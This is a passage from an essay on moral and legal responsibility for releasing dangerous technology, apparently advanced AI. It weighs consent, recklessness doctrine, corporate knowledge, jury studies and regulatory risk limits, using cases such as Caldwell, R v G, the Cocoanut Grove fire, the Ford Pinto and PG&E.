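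Supporters of a launch can reply that a ban also binds people who voted against it. A dying woman who hoped superintelligence would find a cure can't opt out of a ban any more than the 3.2 billion can opt out of a launch. This is a serious reply, but the ban leaves her with an illness she already had, while the launch exposes the others to a new danger. Most people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them, though a utilitarian would disagree.

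Democracies also limit what majorities may do to individuals. A majority may not vote to take someone's kidney, even to save a life. Perhaps a majority can authorise a one-in-a-million risk to everyone but not a 10% risk. That would fit McCarthy's view that the most severe risks normally require the consent of the person exposed.

### Children and future people

More than two billion of the people at risk are children. If they number 2.4 billion, a 60% majority of the world's adults is only 42% of everyone alive.

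Parents may consent for their children, but only within limits. A father may agree to a dangerous heart operation for his sick daughter, but he may not let her ride home with a drunk driver, even if he would take the same ride himself. Rules for medical research likewise limit the risks that scientists may impose on people who can't consent, however useful the results would be to others. By these standards, adults could authorise a catastrophic risk on their children's behalf only if taking it was good for the children. A healthy six-year-old has more years to lose than almost any voter and less need for a quick cure.

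People who don't exist yet can't consent. Wong treats this as one reason why a strict requirement of explicit consent is impossible to meet. But future people can't withhold consent either, so it is odd to accuse a firm of acting without it. A critic who wants to protect them should appeal to their interests instead. A catastrophe that left survivors in a ruined world would harm people born 100 years later, no matter how earlier generations had voted.

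### "Strong public buy-in"

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The organisers object that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". Signatories included Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The statement received more than 50,000 signatures, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

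The text doesn't define buy-in. It might mean 51% support in a referendum or 80% in an opinion poll, in one country or in all of them. Because the text requires both scientific agreement on safety and public buy-in, the public could block a system that scientists agreed was safe.

That possibility made the philosopher Joe Carlsmith hesitate. Carlsmith, who announced in 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, wrote that private firms should not have the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger. When a reader asked why he hadn't signed the Statement, he said he had got stuck on the clause about the public. He wanted to think about what kind of public support should be required for technology that is otherwise safe, especially if the requirement went beyond ordinary democratic decision-making. He supported the right kind of global prohibition on building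 superintelligence until people knew far better how to do so safely, and said he might still sign.

His hesitation seems reasonable if consent matters only because of the danger, since safe products such as dishwashers don't need a public vote. But scientists could agree that superintelligence was controllable and still leave open who would control it, or what would happen to everyone's jobs. Their consensus might also leave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and they have no special authority to decide whether that is low enough. The clause makes most sense as a demand that the public have a say in those matters.

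### What the polls show

Polls suggest that the American public has not accepted how AI is being developed. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

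In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of the respondents, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. When Pew asked a similar question in November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited.

A survey of 2,000 adults from late 2025 asked more directly about superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer reports that 30% said "never", so roughly a third would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the pollster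 Bryson Gillette, gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. The sponsor also organised the Statement, which is a reason for some caution, but independent polls have found broadly similar views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises a September 2026 YouGov poll of 2,051 adults as showing that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it.

None of these questions is about accepting a stated chance of death in return for a stated benefit, so the polls don't show what risk the public would accept. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still be willing to run a small risk for a cancer cure. But the polls do make it hard for a firm to claim that the public already agrees to what it is doing, because a firm that relies on consent has to show that people gave it.

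### What customers agree to

A firm might argue instead that if a billion people use its product, they accept its dangers. The philosopher Bolinger argues in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that communicating consent is enough to give it, but that there are strict limits on which behaviour others may treat as communicating it. A customer who pays $20 a month communicates that she wants the service. It is a stretch to treat her payment as consent to a risk of dying in a catastrophe, particularly if the firm never mentioned that risk when she signed up.

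A customer's use of the product is also weak evidence that she privately accepts the risk. The colleague could have avoided the danger of riding with the drunk driver by taking the bus, but a customer who cancels her subscription loses a useful service and remains in almost exactly the same danger. She might sensibly use the firm's chatbot to write her letters even if she thinks the firm is behaving terribly. Consistent with this explanation, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative.

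Even a customer who gave fully informed, written consent could accept the risk only for herself. A colleague who pays for half the petrol doesn't give the driver permission to endanger a pedestrian. If anything, she becomes partly responsible for the trip. Similarly, a billion subscribers can't consent for the seven billion people who never subscribed.

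## What the risk-taker knows and believes

The colleague who accepted a lift could consent to the danger because she had watched the driver drink. The driver's knowledge also matters, but mainly to how much we should blame him. Suppose a nurse injects a patient from a vial the factory mislabelled, and the patient dies. She did the wrong thing, but nobody would blame her. Another nurse, who injects vitamins thinking they are poison, does her patient no harm but is very much to blame.

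A firm's release could be wrong even though its directors are blameless, if nobody could have known of the danger. Directors who thought a release might kill millions and went ahead for the money could deserve severe blame even if it turned out to be harmless.

### From Caldwell to R v G

For about twenty years, someone in England could be legally reckless without having noticed any danger. The rule came from the case of Caldwell, who set fire to a hotel and said he was too drunk to consider that anyone inside might be at risk. Lord Diplock held that a person was reckless about damaging property if his act created an obvious and serious risk of damage and he either saw some risk and carried on, or gave the matter no thought. Seneviratne explains in *Carry on Caldwell* that "obvious" meant obvious to an ordinary, prudent person. Lawyers call this objective recklessness, as distinct from subjective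 recklessness, which requires the person to have seen the risk himself.

The objective test was hard on people who couldn't have seen the risk. In *Elliott v C*, the lower court found that a 14-year-old girl of below-average intelligence would not have recognised the danger however long she had thought about it. The appeal judges reluctantly ruled that this made no difference.

Two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to some newspapers under a bin behind a shop and left, expecting the papers to burn out on the concrete. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage, and a jury convicted both boys. In October 2003, in *R v G*, the House of Lords overturned the convictions and abandoned the Caldwell test. According to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the judges reasoned that someone who genuinely fails to perceive a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should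 not be convicted of a serious crime for that. A person is now reckless about causing damage only if he is aware of a risk of it and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances he knows of. The judges made an exception for people who miss a risk because they got themselves drunk, so Caldwell's own excuse would still fail.

The word "unreasonable" keeps the test partly objective. A director who sees a danger and sincerely thinks the profits are worth it can still be reckless, because the court decides whether the profits justify the danger.

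The Caldwell test also had a gap, because it covered people who saw a risk and people who never thought about it, but not people who thought about it and wrongly concluded that there was none. Applied to dangerous technology, the test would have made a firm reckless if it never considered whether its product could kill people, but not if it ran a badly flawed safety study and believed the finding that there was no risk. Under *R v G*, neither firm is reckless, though both may be negligent.

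### Believed risks and reasons

Alexander and Ferzan take the subjective approach much further in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They argue that how much blame someone deserves depends on the risks he believes he is imposing on other people and his reasons for imposing them. On their view, neither the actual risk nor the outcome matters, so they reject moral luck entirely.

In a review of the book, Lawford-Smith compares this to weighing things on a scale. The risks as the agent sees them go on one side and his reasons as he sees them go on the other, but he doesn't decide which side is heavier. If he thinks saving a taxi fare justifies a 5% chance of killing a stranger, he is culpable however sincerely he thinks so.

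Alexander and Ferzan set no minimum level of risk for culpability. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, illustrates this with a man who strolls through a crowd only because he hopes that someone will bump into him and get hurt. On their view he is culpable, because his reason has too little value to justify even a minute danger. A firm could therefore be culpable for taking a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe if its reason were bad enough.

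Alexander and Ferzan are more forgiving of people who are badly mistaken. On their account, a director who believes that a product is harmless and will cure cancer is blameless for releasing it, even if any competent engineer could have told him that both beliefs were absurd. In *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, the legal philosopher Alec Walen raises a similar objection about a practical joker who pretends to attack someone. If it never occurs to the joker that his victim might reach for a gun, Alexander and Ferzan can blame him for frightening people but not for putting lives at risk.

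### The driver who thinks he is fine

Many drunk drivers probably underestimate the danger. In a randomised trial, *The hazardous (mis)perception of Self-estimated Alcohol intoxication and Fitness to drivE*, more than a third of the drinkers thought they could still drive legally when they were already over the limit. *Machine learning prediction of blood alcohol concentration* analysed 443,262 readings from people who had guessed their alcohol level before blowing into a breathalyser. On average, they guessed too low by 0.037 percentage points, nearly half the American legal limit. However, *Effects of alcohol intoxication on driving performance, confidence in driving ability* describes earlier research in which people with a blood alcohol level just over 0.08% correctly judged that they were driving badly, although they stopped noticing when they had to do a second task at the same time.

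Suppose a drunk man starts his car sincerely believing that he is as safe a driver as ever. Alexander and Ferzan's view implies that, at that moment, he is no more to blame than a sober driver. But we can also consider what he did earlier. In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander (2011) discusses Mr Decina, who has an epileptic seizure at the wheel and crashes. Decina is not to blame for what happens while he is unconscious, but if he knew when he set off that he had skipped his medication and might have a seizure, he is to blame for setting off, whether or not he has one. Similarly, a man who drives to the pub knowing that he tends to feel invincible after six pints takes a risk while he is still sober.

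By this reasoning, many drunk drivers are blameworthy, but not all. A man who had never driven drunk and had booked a taxi may have foreseen almost no danger when he ordered his first drink, even if he changed his mind at midnight and drove. Under the Model Penal Code's exception for drunkenness, he still counts as reckless. Husak (2012), in *Intoxicants and Culpability*, points out that the code makes no such exception for crimes that require knowledge or purpose, and says nobody has found a principled reason for the difference.

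A harder case is a man who believes, even when sober, that drink doesn't affect his driving. He has driven home drunk 200 times without hurting anyone and thinks the warnings are meant for worse drivers. His record is almost worthless as evidence that he is right, because even on the highest of the earlier estimates, one death outside the car per 39,000 trips, he had a 99.5% chance of making 200 trips without causing such a death. But he doesn't know this, and looking back to when he was sober doesn't show that he knew the risk, because he held the same belief then.

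Lawford-Smith would judge a risk-taker by the risk his evidence supports, while Alexander and Ferzan would judge him by the risk he believes he is taking. She notes that their rule gives offenders a reason to persuade themselves that they are harmless, and that courts can't check what offenders believed.

Alexander and Ferzan reply that people can't control what fails to cross their minds. They imagine a couple who leave their child in a filling bath to greet dinner guests, meaning to go straight back, but become absorbed in conversation and forget, with tragic consequences. Once they have forgotten, the couple can do nothing to make themselves remember. Simons disagrees, and would ask whether they showed the attention and self-control that a community can fairly expect of people in their position. In any case, the confident drunk differs from the couple because he remembers the warnings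 about drunk driving, which he has heard many times, but has decided that they don't apply to him. He could reconsider that decision.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff thinks that failing to notice a risk can be reckless in itself. If a man beats someone savagely and it never occurs to him that his victim might die, this shows how little the victim's life matters to him. Duff calls this accepting the risk. Greenberg (2023), in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, objects that nobody can accept a risk he is unaware of, just as a man who doesn't know that his hammering might break through his neighbour's wall can't stop for that reason. Greenberg thinks awareness makes people more blameworthy because it puts them in a better position to respond to the danger.

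A person can be aware of a risk in this sense without consciously thinking about it at the time. A driver who changes down a gear at a roundabout knows why she is doing it, although she isn't thinking about the reason. So an executive who read the engineers' estimate in March is still aware of the danger when he approves the release in June, even if he is thinking only about the share price.

Vague unease is harder to judge. Alexander and Ferzan count a driver as reckless if she runs a red light with a dim sense that it is dangerous, and they measure her blame by the harm she would name if asked. Simons doubts that there is always a definite answer. An executive might have a bad feeling about a release, and it might be unclear even to him whether he is worried about a million deaths or a week of bad publicity.

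### Clifford's shipowner

The mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford described a more calculating kind of confidence in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants across the ocean. The ship is old, was not well built, and has often needed repairs. People have suggested that it may not be seaworthy, and he wonders whether to have it overhauled, which would be expensive. He tells himself that it has survived many voyages and storms, that Providence will surely protect these unhappy families, and that it is ungenerous to doubt the builders' honesty. By the time the ship leaves, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

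Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincere belief that the ship was safe doesn't excuse him, because he got it by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford thinks that if the ship had been sound and had made this voyage and many others safely, the owner would be just as guilty but wouldn't have been found out.

The owner's best argument is the ship's record, but it is weaker than it sounds. A ship with a 1% chance of sinking on each voyage would still have about a 60% chance of completing fifty voyages, so fifty safe crossings don't rule out a danger that no emigrant family would accept. Past voyages also become a worse guide to the next one as the hull ages.

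Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. One can reject this rule as too strict and still condemn the shipowner. Clifford pointed out that a man can still choose what to do however convinced he is, so the owner could have ordered an inspection even if he felt sure it would find nothing.

Alexander and Ferzan could blame the shipowner for choosing to quiet his doubts while he still had them. If he realised that this might lead him to send out a rotten ship, he was reckless at that moment. But people rarely deceive themselves so knowingly. If his doubts faded over several weeks without his noticing, their account seems to excuse him. That is hard to accept, because he would have had the ship inspected if it had cost him nothing.

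Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat a person as knowing something if he deliberately avoided finding out. Simons defends the doctrine with the example of a courier who thinks there is a 1% chance that his suitcase contains drugs and doesn't look, because he wants to stay in the gang and keep getting paid. Simons considers him roughly as culpable as someone who is 90% sure that it does. A shipowner who cancels a survey because he fears the results is in much the same position.

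A profitable belief can still be reasonable. If the owner had hired an independent surveyor and received a clean report, nobody could reasonably fault his belief that the ship was safe, whether he made a fortune from the voyage or the ship sank. A useful test is whether he would have bought the ship from a rival on the same evidence. If he would have insisted on a survey as a buyer, he should also have insisted on one when other people's lives were at stake. The same test applies to critics of a technology, since a campaigner whose income depends on public alarm also has a motive to accept weak evidence.

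### When nobody knows the odds

A surveyor can inspect a hull and compare it with thousands of others, but a new technology may have no track record, and experts may give wildly different estimates of its danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theorists conventionally call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are not. Strictly speaking, the probabilities are known only for idealised dice and coins, but some estimates are far less reliable than others.

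Suppose a firm could make a new medicine that would save 5,000 lives, but making it could cause an accident that kills a million people. Three equally respected experts put the chance of the accident at one in a million, one in 1,000 and one in ten. The firm can't wait for them to agree, so it needs a rule for deciding whether to make the medicine.

| Rule | Chance of accident used | Expected deaths | May the firm go ahead? |
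|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, using the average | 3.4% | about 34,000 | No |
| Best estimate, using the middle expert | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Worst credible estimate | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | No |
| Burden of proof on the firm | None until the firm has shown that the risk is low | Not calculated | Not yet |

Acting on the best estimate should save the most lives in the long run if the estimates are honest and sensible. But a single figure hides the disagreement. The average and the middle estimate are both reasonable summaries of the same three opinions, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about the release. A firm that picks its method after seeing which one permits the release is reasoning like the shipowner.

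Guarding against the worst credible estimate protects people from overconfident experts, but it gives the most pessimistic expert a veto. If the third expert had said 50%, a firm following this rule would still have ignored the other two. Somebody also has to decide which experts are credible. And refusing to act can have its own worst case. If one credible expert believes that a pandemic will kill two million people unless the firm makes the medicine, the firm has to guard against the worst case of both choices and needs some way to compare them.

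Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a related complaint about AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the idea that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, only judge how plausible they are. They want people to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how companies and governments are building AI into society now. They are right that frightening scenarios can draw attention away from problems we know more about. But if nobody can prove or disprove the scenarios, a firm can't cite the lack of proof as evidence that its product is safe.

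Placing the burden of proof on the firm reverses the usual practice in science, where anyone who claims a new effect has to prove it. That practice keeps mistakes out of textbooks, but it is poorly suited to decisions about safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Grounding the plane when the engine is sound is a much smaller mistake than flying it when the engine is defective. A firm's claim that there is no scientific proof of danger may therefore be true without being a good reason to go ahead.

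Requiring proof also rewards a firm for investigating, whereas under the other rules it may do better by investigating less. But proof takes time, and in this example a delay could lead to up to 5,000 deaths. Complete proof is also impossible. Engineers tested air bags on dummies of many sizes before the bags became standard in cars, but they still injured people in ways the tests had missed. Even an impressive calculation can mislead. If each of three safety valves has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail looks like one in a billion, but one fire in the building might destroy them all.

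Someone therefore has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and this should depend on what would be lost by waiting. Demanding strong evidence seems reasonable when the firm creates the danger, controls the tests and would lose mainly profits by waiting. It is much less reasonable when patients are dying and have no other treatment.

Expert disagreement about the size of a risk also affects blame. A firm that can't say whether the danger is one in a million or one in ten still knows it might be one in ten, so it can't plead ignorance of the risk. But if it chose a sensible rule in advance for dealing with the uncertainty, applied it honestly and got the wrong answer, its directors deserve much less blame than people who never asked how large the risk was.

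### Admitting the danger

Suppose two shipowners each believe their ship has a 5% chance of sinking. One says nothing, and the other prints the figure on every ticket. They are equally aware of the danger, so if they have the same reasons for taking the risk, Alexander and Ferzan's account gives no obvious grounds for blaming the candid owner more. Some heads of AI companies are like the candid owner in that they have publicly given their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

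A shipowner who prints the danger on the ticket seems less blameworthy than one who stays silent, because passengers who read it can stay at home. The silent owner deceives passengers and takes that choice away from them. But the benefit of a warning depends on what people can do with it. If the ship were carrying explosives past a town, a notice on the harbour wall would help only those residents who could leave or persuade the authorities to stop the ship.

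An owner who is candid about a risk makes it much easier to prove that he knew of it, but that alone doesn't make him more blameworthy than an owner who never mentioned a figure. If courts and the public blamed only people who admit to a risk, every firm's lawyers would advise it not to make an estimate. The doctrine of wilful blindness is a partial remedy, because it allows us to blame a firm for choosing not to find out.

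The candid owner should be more worried about the comparison with someone who has never considered the danger. He thought about the danger, estimated the risk and still sent the ship. Alexander and Ferzan think that someone who had more time to reflect before endangering others shows less concern for them than someone who acted in haste. They would presumably say the same about an executive who spends five years giving speeches about the danger and then approves the release. Either man can answer that thinking about the danger also allowed him to take precautions, such as fitting lifeboats to the ship, but the strength of this answer depends on how good the precautions are.

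### What a firm knows

Unlike a single shipowner, a firm may have thousands of employees who disagree about the risk. Its engineers might put the chance of disaster at 1% while a second team puts it at 0.01%, and the chief executive might have read neither report.

One approach is to look only at what the people in charge knew. English criminal law traditionally did this, treating a company's most senior managers as its "directing mind". This has the advantage of relying on the beliefs of actual people. But it gives companies a reason to keep senior managers ignorant, and the larger the firm, the more easily bad news can fail to reach them.

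Another approach is to combine what all the employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report it. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Otherwise, a company could avoid knowing anything by dividing its work into small enough pieces. The court's approach works well when each employee knows some of the facts, but it can be unfair if nobody could reasonably have been expected to combine them. It also can't settle a disagreement. If one employee puts the risk at 1% and another at 0.01%, combining their estimates doesn't establish what the company believed.

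Voting doesn't reliably settle it either. Suppose three directors agree that the release is dangerous only if the system could cause mass harm and the safeguards would fail.

| Director | Could the system cause mass harm? | Would the safeguards fail? | Is the release dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

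Suppose most of a company's board believes that a system could cause mass harm, and most believes that the safeguards would fail, but most also believes that the release is safe. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can't always form consistent views by taking a majority vote on each question, so it needs a procedure for deciding which votes to follow. This board believes the release is dangerous if it is bound by its votes on harm and safeguards, but not if it votes only on whether the release is safe.

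It may be better to ask how the firm handled its employees' views than to look for a single belief. Once the engineers have sent their report to the people who decide on releases, the firm knows that competent staff put the chance of disaster at 1%, but it doesn't have to agree with them. If it asked outsiders to check both estimates and had good grounds for preferring the lower one, it made at worst an honest mistake. If it moved the engineers to another project and kept the report from the board, it suppressed doubts as the shipowner did, though more people took part.

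## How law and regulation treat firms that endanger the public

Police can arrest a drunk driver before he has hurt anyone, but prosecutors rarely charge a company before someone is hurt. Pennsylvania's case against the people who discharged hazardous waste into a mine is an exception. In the best-known American prosecutions of firms and their owners over dangers to the public, the charge was some form of homicide, which prosecutors could not bring until someone had died.

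### Locked exits at the Cocoanut Grove

In November 1942, a fire killed nearly 500 people at the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub controlled by Barnett Welansky. A sixteen-year-old bar boy had lit a match to see a light bulb in a dark corner, and an artificial palm tree caught fire. *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), the decision of the highest court in Massachusetts, describes the club's emergency exits. One door had a bar that should have opened it under pressure from inside, but there was evidence that staff regularly locked it. The judges observed that customers could have slipped out through that door without paying if it had been left unlocked. Another exit was hidden behind wooden doors fastened with a hook, with dining tables in the way, and a rack of coats blocked a third.

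Welansky had been in hospital for twelve days when the fire broke out, and nobody claimed that he started it or wanted anyone to die. Prosecutors charged him with involuntary manslaughter through "wanton or reckless conduct". The jury convicted him on 19 counts, and he received concurrent sentences of twelve to fifteen years. His lawyers argued that he could not be guilty if someone else had caused the fire. The court replied that fire is always a danger in places open to the public, so it was enough that people died because he had recklessly disregarded their safety if a fire broke out, whatever its cause. By the same reasoning, a firm could not excuse itself merely because a careless customer had set off the disaster.

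The court also used a partly objective test of recklessness. Someone who knows facts that would alert a reasonable person to grave danger counts as knowing about the danger, even if he thinks he is being careful. Clifford's shipowner, who sincerely believed his ship was safe, would probably be found reckless under this test.

According to the evidence, the crowd was no larger that night than on earlier Saturdays and the exits were in their usual state, so Welansky had been taking much the same risk for some time. But the court explained that reckless conduct is assault and battery if it injures someone and manslaughter if it kills someone. He had committed neither crime on the Saturdays when nobody was hurt. He had also failed to install fire doors that were in the plans approved by the city's building department, but the judges said that breaking a building law would not by itself prove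 recklessness.

### Ford and PG&E

In August 1978, eighteen-year-old Judy Ulrich was driving a 1973 Ford Pinto in northern Indiana with her sister and her cousin. According to WRTV's *1980* (2020), she had slowed to check the fuel cap when a van hit the car from behind. The car caught fire, and all three died. A local prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide. *Judge Harold R. Staffeldt*, a local history page about the trial judge, says no carmaker had previously faced criminal charges over crash deaths.

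The prosecution of Ford over a Pinto crash tested a 1977 Indiana law on the criminal liability of corporations, The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time in *Judge rules that verdict in Pinto case is up to jury*. The car was older than the law, and the judge let the jury consider only whether Ford had been reckless in pursuing a recall too slowly during the 41 days before the crash. The jury acquitted the company in March 1980 without deciding whether it had been reckless to design and sell the car. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) reports that jurors later said they thought Ford had been negligent, but not to the degree that the homicide law required. A conviction would have brought a fine of at most $30,000.

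In June 2020 Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. KPBS reports that investigators traced the fire to a nearly century-old hook on a power line, which had worn through after decades in a windy canyon. A summary of the grand jury's investigation blamed "a corporate culture of elevating profits over safety". Prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge any individual, according to KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire*. The criminal fine was about $3.5 million, or roughly $40,000 per death, though PG&E had separately agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with fire victims.

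The hook must have been almost as worn a month before the fire, when no prosecutor could have charged PG&E with manslaughter. But KQED's *Cal Fire's Official Finding* mentions other possible offences, under rules that set a minimum distance between power lines and vegetation. A company breaks these rules by leaving a branch too near a line, whether or not a fire starts, just as a driver breaks drunk-driving law at 0.08% blood alcohol whether or not he swerves. In both cases, legislators knew from long experience what tends to kill people and could set a measurable limit.

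### What mock jurors punish

The Pinto became notorious partly because people believed Ford had weighed burn deaths against the cost of a cheap repair. In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist Viscusi examined whether jurors punish companies simply for making such calculations. He gave 489 jury-eligible people a short description of a car accident case. In the main versions, the company had not installed a safer electrical system that would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design. Participants then read standard legal instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant.

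Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision. A follow-up study with 206 people tested two more. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives these results:

| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis; believed the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
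| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the US road safety agency then did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did an analysis, but the company ignored it (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued lives most highly received the largest penalty. By the government's own method, it had made the right decision. The 100,000 cars carried ten expected deaths between them, so each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one. At $3 million a life, removing that danger was worth $300 a car, less than the $400 it cost. (At today's $13.7 million it would be worth $1,370, and the company should have fitted the safer system.)

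Viscusi suspects that the $3 million figure acted as an anchor that jurors felt their award had to exceed. He also thinks that jurors weigh a few hundred dollars against the death of a particular person, rather than against the small risk of death that existed beforehand. Contractualists who hold the ex post view defend much the same comparison, so the jurors may not have been confused.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun doubts that Viscusi's results demonstrate hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once it has happened. Every participant knew about the accident, and Viscusi did not show that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. Participants were given different reasons for the company's decision to leave the car as it was. MacCoun suggests that people's ideas about blame may instead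 conflict with the values behind risk analysis. Someone who thinks it is worse to trade a life for money knowingly than to give the matter little thought would want a larger penalty for the company that did the analysis.

Anchoring and moral disapproval could both have contributed, and we can't tell from the medians how much each did. The participants also answered alone, whereas real juries deliberate. And since they all read about a case in which someone had been harmed, the experiments don't show what people think of a company that took the same risk without harming anyone.

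If real jurors behave this way, a company has a reason not to estimate how many people its product will kill. Viscusi thinks this has already happened at General Motors. In 1999, a jury ordered the company to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel-tank fire, partly because of an old memo that valued a life at $200,000. Fifteen years later, GM paid a $35 million fine for failing to report a faulty ignition switch linked to thirteen deaths. Its 315-page internal report mentioned no safety study of the switch, and staff had been told to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi's explanation could account for the missing studies, but so could ordinary carelessness.

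He proposes legal protection for companies that analyse risks by the government's methods. That seems reasonable for a car, whose buyers bear much of the danger and save the $400. It is less attractive when the danger falls on people who never bought the product, because adding up everyone's gains and losses may favour releasing it even though those people lose.

### How much danger regulators accept

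Regulators openly make the kind of judgment these jurors punished, because they have to decide how likely a fatal accident may be before a plant or aircraft becomes unacceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its safety goals for reactors in 1986. American and European aviation authorities set out their safety goals in guidance on certifying large aircraft. The UK Health and Safety Executive explained its limits for workplaces and industrial sites in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

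| Activity | Danger | Level the regulator uses |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | Prompt death of an average person living near a reactor | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year |
| Nuclear power (US) | Large release of radioactive material | Proposed guideline: below 1 in a million per year of reactor operation |
| Aviation (US and EU) | Any single system failure condition that would destroy an airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
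| Industry (UK) | Death of a worker | Intolerable above about 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Industry (UK) | Death of a member of the public | Intolerable above about 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Industry (UK) | One accident that kills 50 people or more | Intolerable above about 1 in 5,000 a year |

The nuclear figures are goals for the industry, and a plant that misses one does not automatically lose its licence. In the UK, a company whose risk falls between the "intolerable" and "broadly acceptable" levels must keep reducing it until the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

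The aviation figure came from accident records. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed an aircraft had about a hundred possible failure conditions that could destroy it and divided the one-in-ten-million figure equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work to such a strict limit because they can test the components and calculate how often several would fail together. Nobody could derive a similar figure for a technology that has never had a disaster and whose possible failures can't all be listed.

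The British limit on accidents that kill 50 people accounts for how many could die at once, which a limit on each person's risk does not. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone would be "broadly acceptable" for each individual. The British limit of one such accident in 5,000 years allows 0.01 expected deaths a year. Applying that figure to an accident that could kill eight billion people would give a limit of about one in 800 billion a year. For many years, Dutch planners used a stricter guideline, under which an accident that killed ten times as many people had to be a hundred times less likely. Extended to the whole world, it would give a yearly limit of about one in 60 billion trillion. The regulators did not design their rules for human extinction, and no company could prove that it met either number. Still, both calculations suggest that the risk accepted for a chemical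 works would be far too high for a danger to everyone.

A firm's defenders can object that its work could bring benefits that a chemical works doesn't, such as a cure for cancer. Regulators do accept much higher risks when the benefits are large enough. For example, they approve some cancer drugs that kill a noticeable share of the people who take them. But those patients hope to be cured themselves, and they can refuse the drug.

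### What a licence changes

Suppose two chemical plants each have a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing a hundred neighbours. An elected council licensed one after hearing from the neighbours and an independent inspector. The other opened without telling anyone. The second plant's neighbours would probably feel that its owner had treated them much worse, even though the danger is the same. They would have no additional complaint if a licence mattered only because it tends to make plants safer.

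They have good reasons to feel this way. The second owner decided alone how much danger other people should face, which is the kind of unchecked power that Maheshwari and Nyholm object to. Nobody else checked his estimate of the risk, and he stood to profit from a low one. At the licensed plant, someone without that motive checked the figures, and the neighbours can ask the council to close the plant if the owner breaks his promises. A licence can therefore change the moral character of a risk as well as its size.

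Regulatory approval can't make every risk acceptable, and neither an American licence nor an American vote can authorise a danger to the rest of the world. PG&E was heavily regulated, but that did not excuse the worn hook. Approval can even count against a firm that ignores its conditions. The Massachusetts court allowed jurors to hear evidence that the fire doors were missing, partly because it helped to show that Welansky had deliberately neglected his customers' safety.

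### The Trinity test

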